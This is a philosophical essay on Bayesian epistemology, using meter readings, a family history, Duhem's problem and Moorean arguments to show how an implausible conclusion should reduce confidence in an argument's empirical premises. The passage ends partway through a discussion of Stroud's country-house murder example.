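# How an implausible conclusion should bear on the credibility of an argument's empirical premises

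## Premises, conclusions and degrees of belief

An argument can have premises that each look likely and a conclusion that looks very unlikely. If the premises imply the conclusion, at least one of these opinions has to change, and the problem is to decide which one and by how much. This is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers have met it in arguments for scepticism, arguments about the existence of God and arguments for very demanding moral duties. It also comes up in everyday life, where people usually solve it without noticing.

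### Two meter readings

A tenant in a one-room flat reads her electricity meter on the first of each month. On 1 March she writes down 12,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and on 1 April she writes down 52,000. Her notes give her the following argument:

1. By 1 March the flat had used 12,000 kWh in total.
2. By 1 April the flat had used 52,000 kWh in total.
3. Therefore the flat used 40,000 kWh in March.

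The tenant would have had to run about 27 two-kilowatt heaters day and night to use that much in a month. Nobody would believe that, and she would assume she had misread a digit and go back to check the meter.

The subtraction is correct, though, and the argument is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines a valid argument as one whose premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, and the tenant's argument is almost certainly unsound. Both of her premises are empirical. Their truth depends on how the world is, so observation, such as another look at the dial, can support or undermine them.

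People easily confuse doubt about a premise with doubt about validity. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, give an example with two premises. One is that if Britain builds more nuclear plants, its environment will become safer, and the other is that Britain will build them. The conclusion is that Britain's environment will become safer. Many people who take part in reasoning experiments deny that a conclusion like this follows. The argument is valid, but they disbelieve the premise that building more plants will make the environment safer.

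Two opposite inferences share the premise that if both meter readings are right, the flat used 40,000 kWh. Someone who trusts the readings adds that both are right, and infers that the flat used 40,000 kWh. This is modus ponens, in which "C" follows from "if A then C" and "A". Someone who knows how much a one-room flat can consume adds that it did not use 40,000 kWh, and infers that at least one reading is wrong. This is modus tollens, in which "not A" follows from "if A then C" and "not C". Both patterns are valid, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects disputes, on subjects from evolution to embryo selection, in which one side reasons forwards from the premises and the other reasons backwards from the denial of the conclusion. Reasoning backwards does not show the tenant which reading is wrong.

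A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bayesian epistemologists hold that credences should obey the rules of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, for example, a person's credences in them should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses bets to illustrate one reason for this. A person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she loses $5 whether the claim is true or false.

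Suppose that the tenant gives credence 0.60 to only the April reading being wrong, 0.30 to only the March reading being wrong, 0.09 to both being wrong and 0.01 to both being right. These are her priors, the credences she holds before the next piece of evidence. She then finds a photograph that proves the March reading right. Following conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning, she drops the possibilities that the photograph rules out (0.30 and 0.09) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The remaining 0.60 and 0.01 become about 0.98 and 0.02, still in the ratio of sixty to one. Her credence in the April reading has fallen from 0.31 to about 0.02, although the photograph does not show the meter in April, because she was already nearly sure that the two readings could not both be right.

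### What validity requires of credences

If an argument is valid, a coherent person must give its conclusion at least as much credence as all its premises together. Edgington (1995) gives a short proof in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. The conclusion is true in every possibility where all the premises are true, so it has at least their joint probability. It may have more, because it may also be true in possibilities where some premise is false. The tenant therefore cannot coherently give 0.98 to both readings being right and 0.01 to the flat having used 40,000 kWh.

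People usually judge premises one at a time, however, and a further result covers this case. Let the improbability of a claim be one minus its probability. The improbability of the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. With *u* for improbability, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ for the premises and *C* for the conclusion:

*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*A*₁) + *u*(*A*₂) + … + *u*(*A*ₙ)

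The logician Ernest Adams, who wrote "uncertainty" for improbability, made this bound the starting point of his work on reasoning from uncertain premises; Suppes had established it in 1966. The proof takes a few lines:

- The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So *u*(*C*) is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
- With two premises, that probability is *u*(*A*₁) + *u*(*A*₂) minus the probability that both are false, because the sum counts the double failures twice. It is therefore no greater than the sum.
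- Each further premise adds at most its own improbability, by the same reasoning.

Edgington offers a model that needs no algebra. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.7.

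Take an argument with five premises and a credence of 0.9 in each. The improbabilities add up to 0.5, so the bound guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.5. Conversely, if someone gives the conclusion a credence of 0.01, its improbability is 0.99, and the improbabilities of the five premises must add up to at least that much. At least one premise must then have an improbability of 0.198 or more, which means a credence of about 0.80 or lower. But it is coherent to give all five premises a credence of 0.80, and so to think each four times as likely to be true as false, while being 99 per cent sure that the conclusion is false.

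This can happen in a raffle with five tickets, one of which will win unless the organisers cancel the draw. The chance that they cancel is 1 per cent. The five premises are that ticket 1 will not win, that ticket 2 will not win, and so on. Each has a probability of 0.802, but together they imply that no ticket will win, which has a probability of only 0.01. If the chance of cancellation is 50 per cent, each premise has a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion has a probability of 0.5, the minimum that the bound allows. The raffle is a small version of the lottery paradox, in which a million premises of this kind are each almost certain and the conclusion is almost certainly false.

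In the raffle, no two premises can be false together, and anyone who keeps five premises at 0.80 and the conclusion at 0.01 must believe that this is almost certainly true of those premises too. The five improbabilities add up to 1.00, which is the expected number of false premises. The probability that at least one is false accounts for at least 0.99 of that sum, leaving at most 0.01 for the probability that a second is also false. This person must therefore be at least 98 per cent confident that exactly one of the five premises is false, which would be a strange thing to believe about premises on unrelated matters. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some makes no difference to the probability of the others, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Five independent premises at 0.80 give about 0.33, far above 0.01. To bring the product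 down to 0.01, at least one of the five would have to be at about 0.40 or lower.

| Credence in each of five premises | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | Minimum if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.03 |

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, deliberately leave the assumption that premises are independent out of the bound. They regard it as an inductive assumption, which logic does not supply. Someone who multiplies the premises' probabilities therefore adds a claim about the world that needs its own support.

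The bound is also too pessimistic when an argument does not need all of its premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a credence of 0.99. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every report, and the improbabilities add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. This conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.79, whether or not the errors are independent.

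### Craig's rule for good arguments

The philosopher William Lane Craig, known for defending arguments for the existence of God, long taught that a valid argument is good if each premise is more probable than its denial. His reason, as he explains in *Deductive Arguments and Probability* (2016), was that anyone who thinks each premise is true, and sees that the premises imply the conclusion, should think the conclusion is true as well.

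Craig's rule works for an argument with a single premise. With two premises at 0.51, the bound guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 0.02, and with three or more premises at 0.51 it guarantees nothing. The raffle argument satisfies the rule, since every premise has a probability of 0.80, but its conclusion is almost certainly false.

Craig himself came to see the rule as inadequate after reading McGrew and Depoe (2013), *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument*, and corresponding with McGrew. He now accepts that the premises must be more probable than not when taken together to guarantee a conclusion that is more probable than not. McGrew's reason is that a set of premises implies its own conjunction, so if the conjunction is not more probable than not, at least one consequence of the premises already fails the test. With five premises, a credence above 0.9 in each is enough to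 meet the new standard, but a credence above 0.5 in each is not.

Craig says that his own arguments meet this requirement. Some of them have very few premises, one of which he regards as nearly certain, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the other. This is a legitimate way to meet the requirement, but the dispute then becomes how much credence to give the remaining premise, which the bound does not determine.

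### Why the premises set a floor

Craig's correspondent had raised a different objection. He imagined three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.75, multiplied the probabilities to get about 0.42, and took this to be the highest probability the conclusion could have. Craig correctly replied that it is the lowest.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Suppose the tenant's meter read 500 kWh too high on both dates. Both of her premises would be false, but the difference between the true totals would still be 40,000 kWh. The probability of a conclusion is therefore the probability that all the premises are true plus the probability that the conclusion is true although some premise is false. In the correspondent's example, the first probability is 0.42. If the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true when some premise is false, the second is half of the remaining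 0.58, or 0.29, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.71.

The form of an argument sometimes also sets an upper limit on the probability of its conclusion. Evans and colleagues consider a modus ponens argument in which "if A then C" has a probability of 0.8 and "A" has a probability of 0.9. If the probability of the conditional is the probability of C given A, then A and C are both true with a probability of 0.72. A is false with a probability of 0.10, and C may be true in all, some or none of those cases. So the probability of C can be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82.

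The philosopher Gary Drescher, whom *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes at length, distinguishes invalidating an argument (finding a false premise or a step that does not follow) from countering it (arguing for the opposite conclusion). Invalidating an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but inferring that the conclusion is therefore false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

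The same relation also limits how probable the premises can be together. If the conclusion has a probability of 0.01, the probability that all the premises are true is at most 0.01, however plausible each one looks separately. This limit is the only reason an implausible conclusion can bear on empirical premises.

### Which credence should give way

People often hold credences that break these rules, partly because they do not consider the relevant claims side by side. Evans and colleagues asked participants to assign probabilities to the premises and conclusions of simple arguments. Participants followed the rules more often than chance would predict, and did much better when they saw the statements grouped as an argument than when they rated them in separate tasks. *On the role of deduction in reasoning from uncertain premises* (Cruz de Echeverria Loebell, 2018) reports ten experiments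 on 23 forms of inference and also finds that people broadly follow the rules.

Harman (1984) describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, in which "there is subtracting as well as adding". A person who notices that her beliefs imply some further claim may come to believe it, or may give up one of the beliefs that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* presents this as an objection to the principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply: when the implied claim conflicts with the evidence, the reasonable course is to abandon a premise.

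The tenant could restore coherence by accepting that her flat used 40,000 kWh. Her credences would then obey every rule of probability, but she would still be wrong to do it, because she has far better evidence about what a small flat can use than about how carefully she read a row of digits. Only that comparison of evidence, which comes from outside the argument, shows which credence she should revise. In a dispute where the premises have serious support and the conclusion merely seems incredible, coherence still requires changing at least one credence but does not determine which.

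## What should change when the premises are found to entail the conclusion

A man is writing his family's history. According to his notes, his grandfather was born in 1921 and joined the army in 1934. He also believes that his grandfather was at least fourteen when he joined, because he has read that the army took nobody younger. He has never compared these beliefs. When he subtracts the dates, he finds that his grandfather would have been twelve or thirteen.

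He has learned nothing new about his grandfather or the army, yet he cannot keep all his credences where they were. Adams's bound determines which combinations of credences are coherent, but not which of them he should adopt. Conditionalization does determine that, provided he can treat discovering the entailment as learning something.

### Learning a logical fact

Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent the man's discovery. An ideal Bayesian gives probability 0 to every contradiction, and so to the premises of a valid argument being true while its conclusion is false. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. An omniscient reasoner would have connected the two dates with the age from the start, so would have had nothing to update on. Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a more realistic theory must let people be unsure whether one claim implies another until they have worked it out.

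Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) uses the idea to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades about an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it. The result greatly strengthened the case for the theory. But if scientists were already certain of the shift, conditionalizing on it could not change their credence in anything. Garber's solution is that they learned that the theory implies the shift, and that they should conditionalize on that.

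Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the puzzle. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds serious internal difficulties in Garber's proposal and its successors, and thinks an ordinary Bayesian solution is available. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which replace strict implication with a looser explanatory link, are either unsound or under-motivated. Neither objection gives the man a reason to keep his old credences, so he still needs some way to revise them even if Garber's account of Mercury fails.

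More generally, the rules of probability may not suit logical uncertainty. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, distinguishes uncertainty due to missing information about the world from uncertainty due to limited powers of reasoning. Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, and someone who knows only that it is odd would naturally give 1/5 to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. MacFie thinks these degrees of belief make sense as fair betting odds, but he does not assume that they must obey every rule Bayesians derive for ordinary uncertainty. The calculation below does assume that a person who discovers an entailment should conditionalize on it, which is a modest assumption when there are only a few possibilities and the discovery just removes one of them.

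### Ruling out one of four possibilities

Let *A* be the claim that all the premises are true, with prior *a*, and let *C* be the conclusion, with prior *c*. Suppose the reasoner treats *A* and *C* as independent before discovering the entailment, as the man does with the dates and the early enlistment. There are four possibilities. The last two columns of the table show the case in which he gives the dates a credence of 0.9 and the early enlistment 0.01.

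| Possibility | Prior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *C* | *ac* | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| *A* and not *C* | *a*(1 − *c*) | 0.891 | 0 |
| not *A* and *C* | (1 − *a*)*c* | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| not *A* and not *C* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) | 0.099 | 0.908 |

The discovery rules out "*A* and not *C*". The other three possibilities add up to 1 − *a*(1 − *c*), so conditionalizing divides each of them by this total. *A* is now true only in the first row, and *C* is true in the first and third. The new credences are therefore:

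- for the premises together, *ac* / (1 − *a*(1 − *c*))
- for the conclusion, *c* / (1 − *a*(1 − *c*))

With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.01, the probability of the premises falls to 0.083 and that of the conclusion rises to 0.092. The man should now think at least one date is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose instead that he had heard of the army taking younger boys as drummers, and so gave the early enlistment a credence of 0.2. His credence in the premises then falls only to 0.64 and his credence in the conclusion rises to 0.71, so he should think that his grandfather probably did join before fourteen. The two cases differ only in how unlikely he found the conclusion beforehand.

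The rule is easier to see using odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. Discovering the entailment multiplies the odds on the premises by *c* and divides the odds on the conclusion by 1 − *a*. In the first case, the odds on the dates start at 9 to 1 and fall to 0.09 to 1. Premises that start with a credence of 0.9 stay more likely than not only if the conclusion started with a credence above about 0.11.

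When the premises start out very likely and the conclusion very unlikely, both probabilities end up near *c* / (*c* + *u*), where *u* is the improbability of the premises together. The outcome depends on whether the reasoner was surer of the premises or surer that the conclusion was false. Two people who agree closely at the start can therefore end up with very different probabilities. Suppose the man's sister gives the dates a probability of 0.99 and the early enlistment 0.05, while he gives them 0.95 and 0.01. After the subtraction, she gives the early enlistment 0.84 and he gives it 0.17. Neither has made a mistake in updating, although she reasons by modus ponens and he by modus tollens.

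In every one of these cases, the premises become less probable and the conclusion more probable, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. The discovery rules out the possibility that the premises are true and the conclusion false, so it can only take probability away from the premises and from the denial of the conclusion. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) prove this in *Learning From Conditionals* without assuming independence, and credit Popper and Miller with first noticing it in 1983.

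Someone who rejects a premise because the conclusion is incredible should still think the conclusion more probable than before. In the first case, the man ends up confident that a date is wrong, but his credence in the early enlistment has risen about ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.092. Someone who accepts the conclusion should likewise be less sure of the premises than before, as the sister is. The only exceptions are a person who was already certain that the conclusion was false, whose credence in it stays the same, and a person who was already certain of the premises, whose credence in them stays the same.

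### Premises and conclusions that were already linked

People often sense that two claims are connected before they see that one implies the other. The man may have a vague memory of his grandfather as a very young recruit, and may associate it with the dates in his notes. In that case, he considers the early enlistment more likely if the dates are right than if they are wrong.

The general formulas drop the assumption of independence and use one extra number, *p*, the reasoner's earlier credence in *C* given *A*. Credence in the premises becomes *ap* / (1 − *a*(1 − *p*)), and credence in the conclusion becomes *c* / (1 − *a*(1 − *p*)). The odds on the premises are multiplied by *p* instead of *c*. In the next table, the starting credences stay at 0.9 for the premises and 0.2 for the conclusion, and only *p* varies.

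| Credence in *C* if *A* is true | Credence in *C* if *A* is false | Premises after | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the reasoner already thought the conclusion was much more likely if the premises were true, so the discovery removes less probability and both credences move less than under independence. In the last row, he had taken the premises as evidence against the conclusion. The discovery corrects a larger mistake, so his credence in the premises falls further than under independence and his credence in the conclusion rises further.

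When the premises start at 0.9, these differences are fairly small for the premises, because a credence of 0.2 in the conclusion keeps *p* within a narrow range, no higher than about 0.22. When the premises start nearer to 0.5, *p* can lie much further from *c*, and assuming independence without checking can give a badly wrong answer.

### Dividing the loss among the premises

An argument's premises seldom deserve equal confidence. Suppose the man has a credence of 0.95 in the birth year, which comes from a certificate, and 0.60 in the enlistment year, which comes from a cousin's memory. He gives the early enlistment a credence of 0.05 and treats all three as independent.

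The possibility to remove is that both dates are right and the grandfather was at least fourteen. Its probability is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.5415, which leaves 0.4585. All of it comes out of the credence in each date:

- birth year: (0.95 − 0.5415) / 0.4585 = 0.89
- enlistment year: (0.60 − 0.5415) / 0.4585 = 0.13
- early enlistment: 0.05 / 0.4585 = 0.11

Nearly all the doubt should fall on the cousin's memory. If the birth year is right, there is still a good chance that the enlistment year is wrong, which would resolve the conflict. If the enlistment year is right, only an error in the certificate or a real under-age enlistment could resolve the conflict, and both are unlikely. In general, the odds on each premise are multiplied by the probability that, if that premise is true, another premise is false or the conclusion is true. This probability is 0.43 for the birth year and about 0.10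 for the enlistment year.

Even so, the birth year has lost more credibility than the drop from 0.95 to 0.89 suggests, since the probability that the certificate is wrong has doubled. Jon Dorling (1982) warns in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that the usual probability scale creates this kind of illusion. If a claim at 0.95 becomes three times as likely to be false, it falls to 0.85, which looks minor, but the same tripling takes a claim from 0.75 to 0.25.

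When an argument has many premises, finding that they entail an implausible conclusion can still leave each premise probable. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion has a probability of 0.01, discovering the entailment lowers each premise to about 0.76, so each is still about three times as likely to be true as false. The probability that all five are true falls from 0.59 to 0.014, while the conclusion rises only to 0.024. The reasoner should be nearly certain that at least one premise is false, but has no good reason to single one out.

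### Duhem's problem

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised a similar problem about experiments in the early twentieth century. A scientific theory rarely predicts anything without auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work or that no unknown force is acting. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false, but logic does not show which. Duhem's problem differs from the man's because scientists have observed the failure, so their credence in the predicted result is close to 0 and they can only adjust by lowering their credence in the premises.

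Dorling proposed a Bayesian solution in 1979, using an episode from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for this, and scientists took the result as a triumph for Newton. The astronomer John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected theory no longer fitted the observations. Scientists kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that effects such as tidal friction were too small to alter the earth's rotation and therefore the moon's apparent motion. Some philosophers of science had used cases like this to argue that scientists protect their favourite theories dogmatically.

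Dorling gave the theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis a prior of 0.6. He then asked how well each combination of the two would explain the moon's motion:

- If the auxiliary hypothesis is false, an unknown physical effect could produce the observed motion, whether or not Newton was right.
- If both are true, the observed motion is impossible.
- If Newton was wrong but the auxiliary hypothesis is true, some rival theory must explain the motion. Dorling judged that only about 2 per cent of the credence that scientists gave to rival theories belonged to ones that could do so, because most rivals faced the same difficulty as Newton's theory.

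The observed motion then has a relative probability of 0.4 if Newton was right and 0.412 if he was wrong, so the probability of his theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds on the auxiliary hypothesis fall by a factor of 500, which lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.003.

When Dorling returned to the example in 1982, he found that the theory survived mainly because its rivals could not explain the observation either. Its higher initial probability played only a minor part. The table below compares his results with those that would follow if every rival theory had predicted the moon's motion.

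| Theory before | Auxiliary before | After, if 2% of rivals explain the motion | After, if all rivals explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | theory 0.90, auxiliary 0.003 | theory 0.78, auxiliary 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | theory 0.56, auxiliary 0.07 | theory 0.13, auxiliary 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | theory 0.75, auxiliary 0.17 | theory 0.08, auxiliary 0.91 |

In the second and third rows, the auxiliary hypothesis starts out more probable than the theory and still takes most of the blame, provided that few rivals explain the motion. Dorling thinks this seldom happens in the social sciences, where a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result is usually easy to find. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Most rival theories could easily accommodate rising living standards, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

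The same point applies to the family history. If the certificate is wrong, the most likely mistake is a clerk's slip of one year, which would still leave the recruit implausibly young. If the cousin's memory is wrong, the true date could easily be 1939. The man should therefore blame the cousin's memory more than the independent calculation suggests, and he might blame it even if he trusted it more than the certificate at first. To decide how much confidence to lose in each premise, he has to ask how likely the conclusion would be if that premise were false, as well as how likely the premise is.

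Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, is sceptical of this approach and refers to "Dorling's homework problem". A Bayesian who knows which hypothesis scientists blamed can look for priors that yield that verdict, and different priors would have yielded another. Dorling had anticipated part of this objection. He says he chose his numbers by estimating how scientists of the time would have bet, without assuming that the result would vindicate them. He also says that credences in the auxiliary hypothesis from a little below 0.5 up to 0.99 give the same qualitative result. But the result is much more sensitive to his figure of 2 per cent for the rivals, which is also an estimate. The calculation shows that the scientists could have been reasonable, but not that they were, unless they really held something like these credences.

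Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think that the blame cannot be divided. He proposed to isolate the effect that the evidence has only by refuting the combination of theory and auxiliary hypothesis, which amounts to using the last column of the table. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this idealization is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Dorling's example supports them, since with his main priors the idealization gives the auxiliary hypothesis a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.003. The idealization is more reasonable for someone who has just discovered an entailment. When the man did his subtraction, he made no new observation and learned only that one combination of his beliefs is impossible.

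### Whether to learn a conditional in this way

The calculations so far have treated "if *A* then *C*" as a material conditional, a claim that is false only when *A* is true and *C* is false. Several philosophers argue that people should not learn conditionals this way, because doing so always lowers their credence in *A*. Eva and colleagues discuss two of the best-known counterexamples, from Igor Douven and his co-authors.

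In the first example, Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He thinks she probably failed a recent exam. He then hears that if she passed, her father will take her skiing, and he becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues reply that Harry has learned two things, the conditional and that Sue was buying a ski outfit. The conditional alone would lower his credence that she passed, but the two together raise it.

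The second example is harder to answer. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel with a view of the sunset. Sarah thinks it may rain, but that they could sit inside if it does. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains they cannot have their drinks. This should clearly not change Sarah's credence in rain.

Suppose Sarah's credence in rain is 0.3, her credence that something will keep them from sitting inside is 0.1, and she treats the two as independent. They will miss their drinks only if both happen, which has a probability of 0.03. If she simply rules out "rain and drinks", which has a probability of 0.27, her credence in rain falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04, so news about a wedding would have made her almost certain of dry weather.

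Eva and colleagues answer that Sarah also learns from Marian's remark that something will keep them from sitting inside. To get the correct result, she must conditionalize on this too. Her credence in rain then returns to 0.03/0.10, or 0.3, and her credence that they will miss their drinks rises from 0.03 to 0.3.

Sarah's confidence that they would have their drinks came entirely from her initial beliefs about rain and seating. When she learned that one of those beliefs was wrong, she had no other support for that confidence, and the premise about rain became no less credible. In contrast, the man's doubt about an under-age enlistment comes from what he has read about the army, so it would survive any correction to his notes. The formulas for independent premises and conclusions therefore fit his case but not hers.

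Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, hold that a person who learns "if *A* then *C*" learns that her new credence in *C* given *A* should have a certain value. They do not treat the conditional as a material conditional. Many sets of credences meet this requirement, and on their view she should adopt the one closest to her old credences, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from them. This divergence is the sum, over all possibilities, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.

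For valid arguments, the choice of method makes no difference. If the premises *A* guarantee the conclusion *C*, the credence in *C* given *A* must be 1, so "*A* and not *C*" must have probability 0. The smallest change that achieves this is to remove that possibility and rescale the others in proportion. Eva and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same credences as conditioning on the material conditional. If the premises start at 0.9 and the conclusion is independent of them at 0.2, credence in the premises still falls to 0.64, even for someone who dislikes material conditionals.

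### When the premises only make the conclusion probable

The methods give different results for the premises when the link between premises and conclusion is uncertain. Suppose the man's notes put the birth on 20 November 1921 and the enlistment in 1935. If both dates are right, his grandfather was still thirteen unless he enlisted in the last weeks of the year, so the probability that he enlisted before fourteen is about 0.9. Suppose we again assign a probability of 0.9 to the dates and 0.2 to the early enlistment.

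| Method | Premises after | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the material conditional to 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Smallest change, Kullback–Leibler | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Smallest change, inverse Kullback–Leibler | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The first method raises the credence in "not both *A* and not *C*" from 0.28 to 0.9 and keeps the relative credences of the possibilities where it is true, and of those where it is false. Eva and Hartmann give a counterexample. Suppose that there is gold in exactly one of four regions, the north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east, and that each has a credence of 0.25. Someone then says that if the gold is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is one half. That was already the probability, so no credence should change. But the material conditional, "not both in the west and outside the south-west", had a credence of 0.75. The method lowers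 this to 0.5, which doubles the credence in the north-west to 0.5.

Both of the other methods pass this test, but they differ in whether they lower the probability of the premises. The inverse measure swaps the old and new probabilities in the Kullback–Leibler sum. It leaves the premises' probabilities unchanged, so only the conclusion's probability changes. Eva and colleagues prefer it because it minimises expected inaccuracy, calculated from the reasoner's old credences using a standard logarithmic score, and agrees with the usual Bayesian rules for learning ordinary claims.

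The measure Eva and colleagues prefer has an awkward consequence for arguments with implausible conclusions. If the premises make the conclusion 99.9 per cent probable, credence in the premises stays at 0.9, but if they make the conclusion certain, it drops to 0.64. Eva and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that only a certain link rules out the premises being true while the conclusion is false. Still, it is hard to see why the last tenth of a per cent should matter so much. The ordinary Kullback–Leibler measure has no such jump, since the credence it gives approaches 0.64 as the link approaches certainty.

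Eva and colleagues also recognise that leaving the premises alone is sometimes wrong. They imagine a scientist, Lena, who is confident that an experiment will not have a certain outcome. She then learns that one of her hypotheses makes this outcome very probable, and she sharply lowers her credence in the hypothesis. To allow for this, they add the requirement that if the reasoner's credence in the consequent was below 0.5 beforehand, her credence in the antecedent must fall. This gives the right direction of change for an implausible conclusion but not the amount. By the inverse measure, the smallest change is no change, so any fall, however tiny, would meet the requirement. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don’t Learn from Conditionals*, argue that the strategy is neither very general nor always rational, and that a generalised version also fails.

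Eva and Hartmann point out a further choice that arises only when the link is uncertain. A person who partly trusts the claim "if *A* then *C*" can take it to mean that *C* is probable given *A*, or that *A* is improbable given that *C* is false. These are equivalent when the link is certain but can differ greatly when it is not. Suppose the man takes the claim in the first way, giving *C* a probability of 0.9 given *A*. If he keeps his credence in the dates at 0.9, his credence in the early enlistment rises from 0.2 to 0.83. Suppose instead he takes it in the second way, giving *A* a probability of 0.1 given that *C* is false. If he keeps his credence in the early enlistment at 0.2, his credence in the dates falls from 0.9 to 0.26. Which credence he should hold fixed depends on whether he has better evidence for the dates or for the army's rule about age.

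## The case for rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

In 1939 the philosopher G. E. Moore offered a proof that things exist outside our minds. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and added that hands are things outside our minds. A sceptic argues that Moore does not know that he is not a brain in a vat with false experiences, and that if he does not know that, he does not know that he has hands. The usual Moorean answer is that he obviously does know that he has hands, so one of the sceptic's premises must be false. An argument that rejects a premise because the conclusion is implausible is called a Moorean argument.

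David Lewis gave the idea a general form in 1996. A Moorean fact, on his definition, is something that "we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against it. Someone who answers an argument by citing a Moorean fact may be making up to three claims:

- The denial of the conclusion is more certain than at least one premise.
- It is reasonable to reject the argument without saying which premise is false.
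- It is reasonable to remain as confident as before that the conclusion is false.

Each claim can hold without the next, and the last is much the hardest to defend.

### Comparing plausibility

Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* (2001), gives what he thinks is the strongest version of Moore's reply. One of Moore's targets was the philosopher McTaggart's claim that time is unreal. If time is unreal, Moore did not have his breakfast before his lunch. A valid argument for McTaggart's claim shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion. Lycan therefore compares the plausibility of the premises with the plausibility of denying the conclusion. Moore remembers having breakfast first, as he always does. McTaggart's argument relies on an abstract premise about what kind of property pastness is, and Lycan says McTaggart provided no evidence for it.

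Critics have accused Moore of begging the question, or of giving common sense a privilege that he denies to the sceptic. Lycan replies that Moore needs no such privilege, because his belief about breakfast is more plausible than the sceptic's premises by any reasonable standard.

The rules of probability largely support this reasoning. The premises are no more likely to all be true than the least likely of them is. So if we are more confident that the conclusion is false than that any one of the premises is true, we are also more confident that it is false than that all the premises are true. If we also treated the conclusion as independent of the premises before learning that they entail it, learning this will always leave it more likely than not that at least one premise is false.

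Someone assessing a long argument should compare the denial of the conclusion with all the premises together. This corrects Lycan's question, which is whether a premise or the denial is the least plausible claim of all. Suppose an argument has five independent premises at 0.95 and a conclusion at 0.10. The denial, at 0.90, is the least plausible of the six claims, which suggests giving it up. But the five premises together have a probability of only 0.77. After discovering that the premises entail the conclusion, the reasoner should give the conclusion a probability of about 0.33, so the denial is still twice as likely to be true as the conclusion.

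The comparison can also mislead if the argument removes the support for one of the beliefs. Lycan discusses an example from Barry Stroud, a critic of Moore. Someone has murdered a duke in a country house. The duke's secretary gives a detective's apprentice a list of the people in the house. The apprentice rules out all of them except the butler and announces that he knows the butler did it. The detective points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice cannot reply, "I know the butler did it, so you are wrong."

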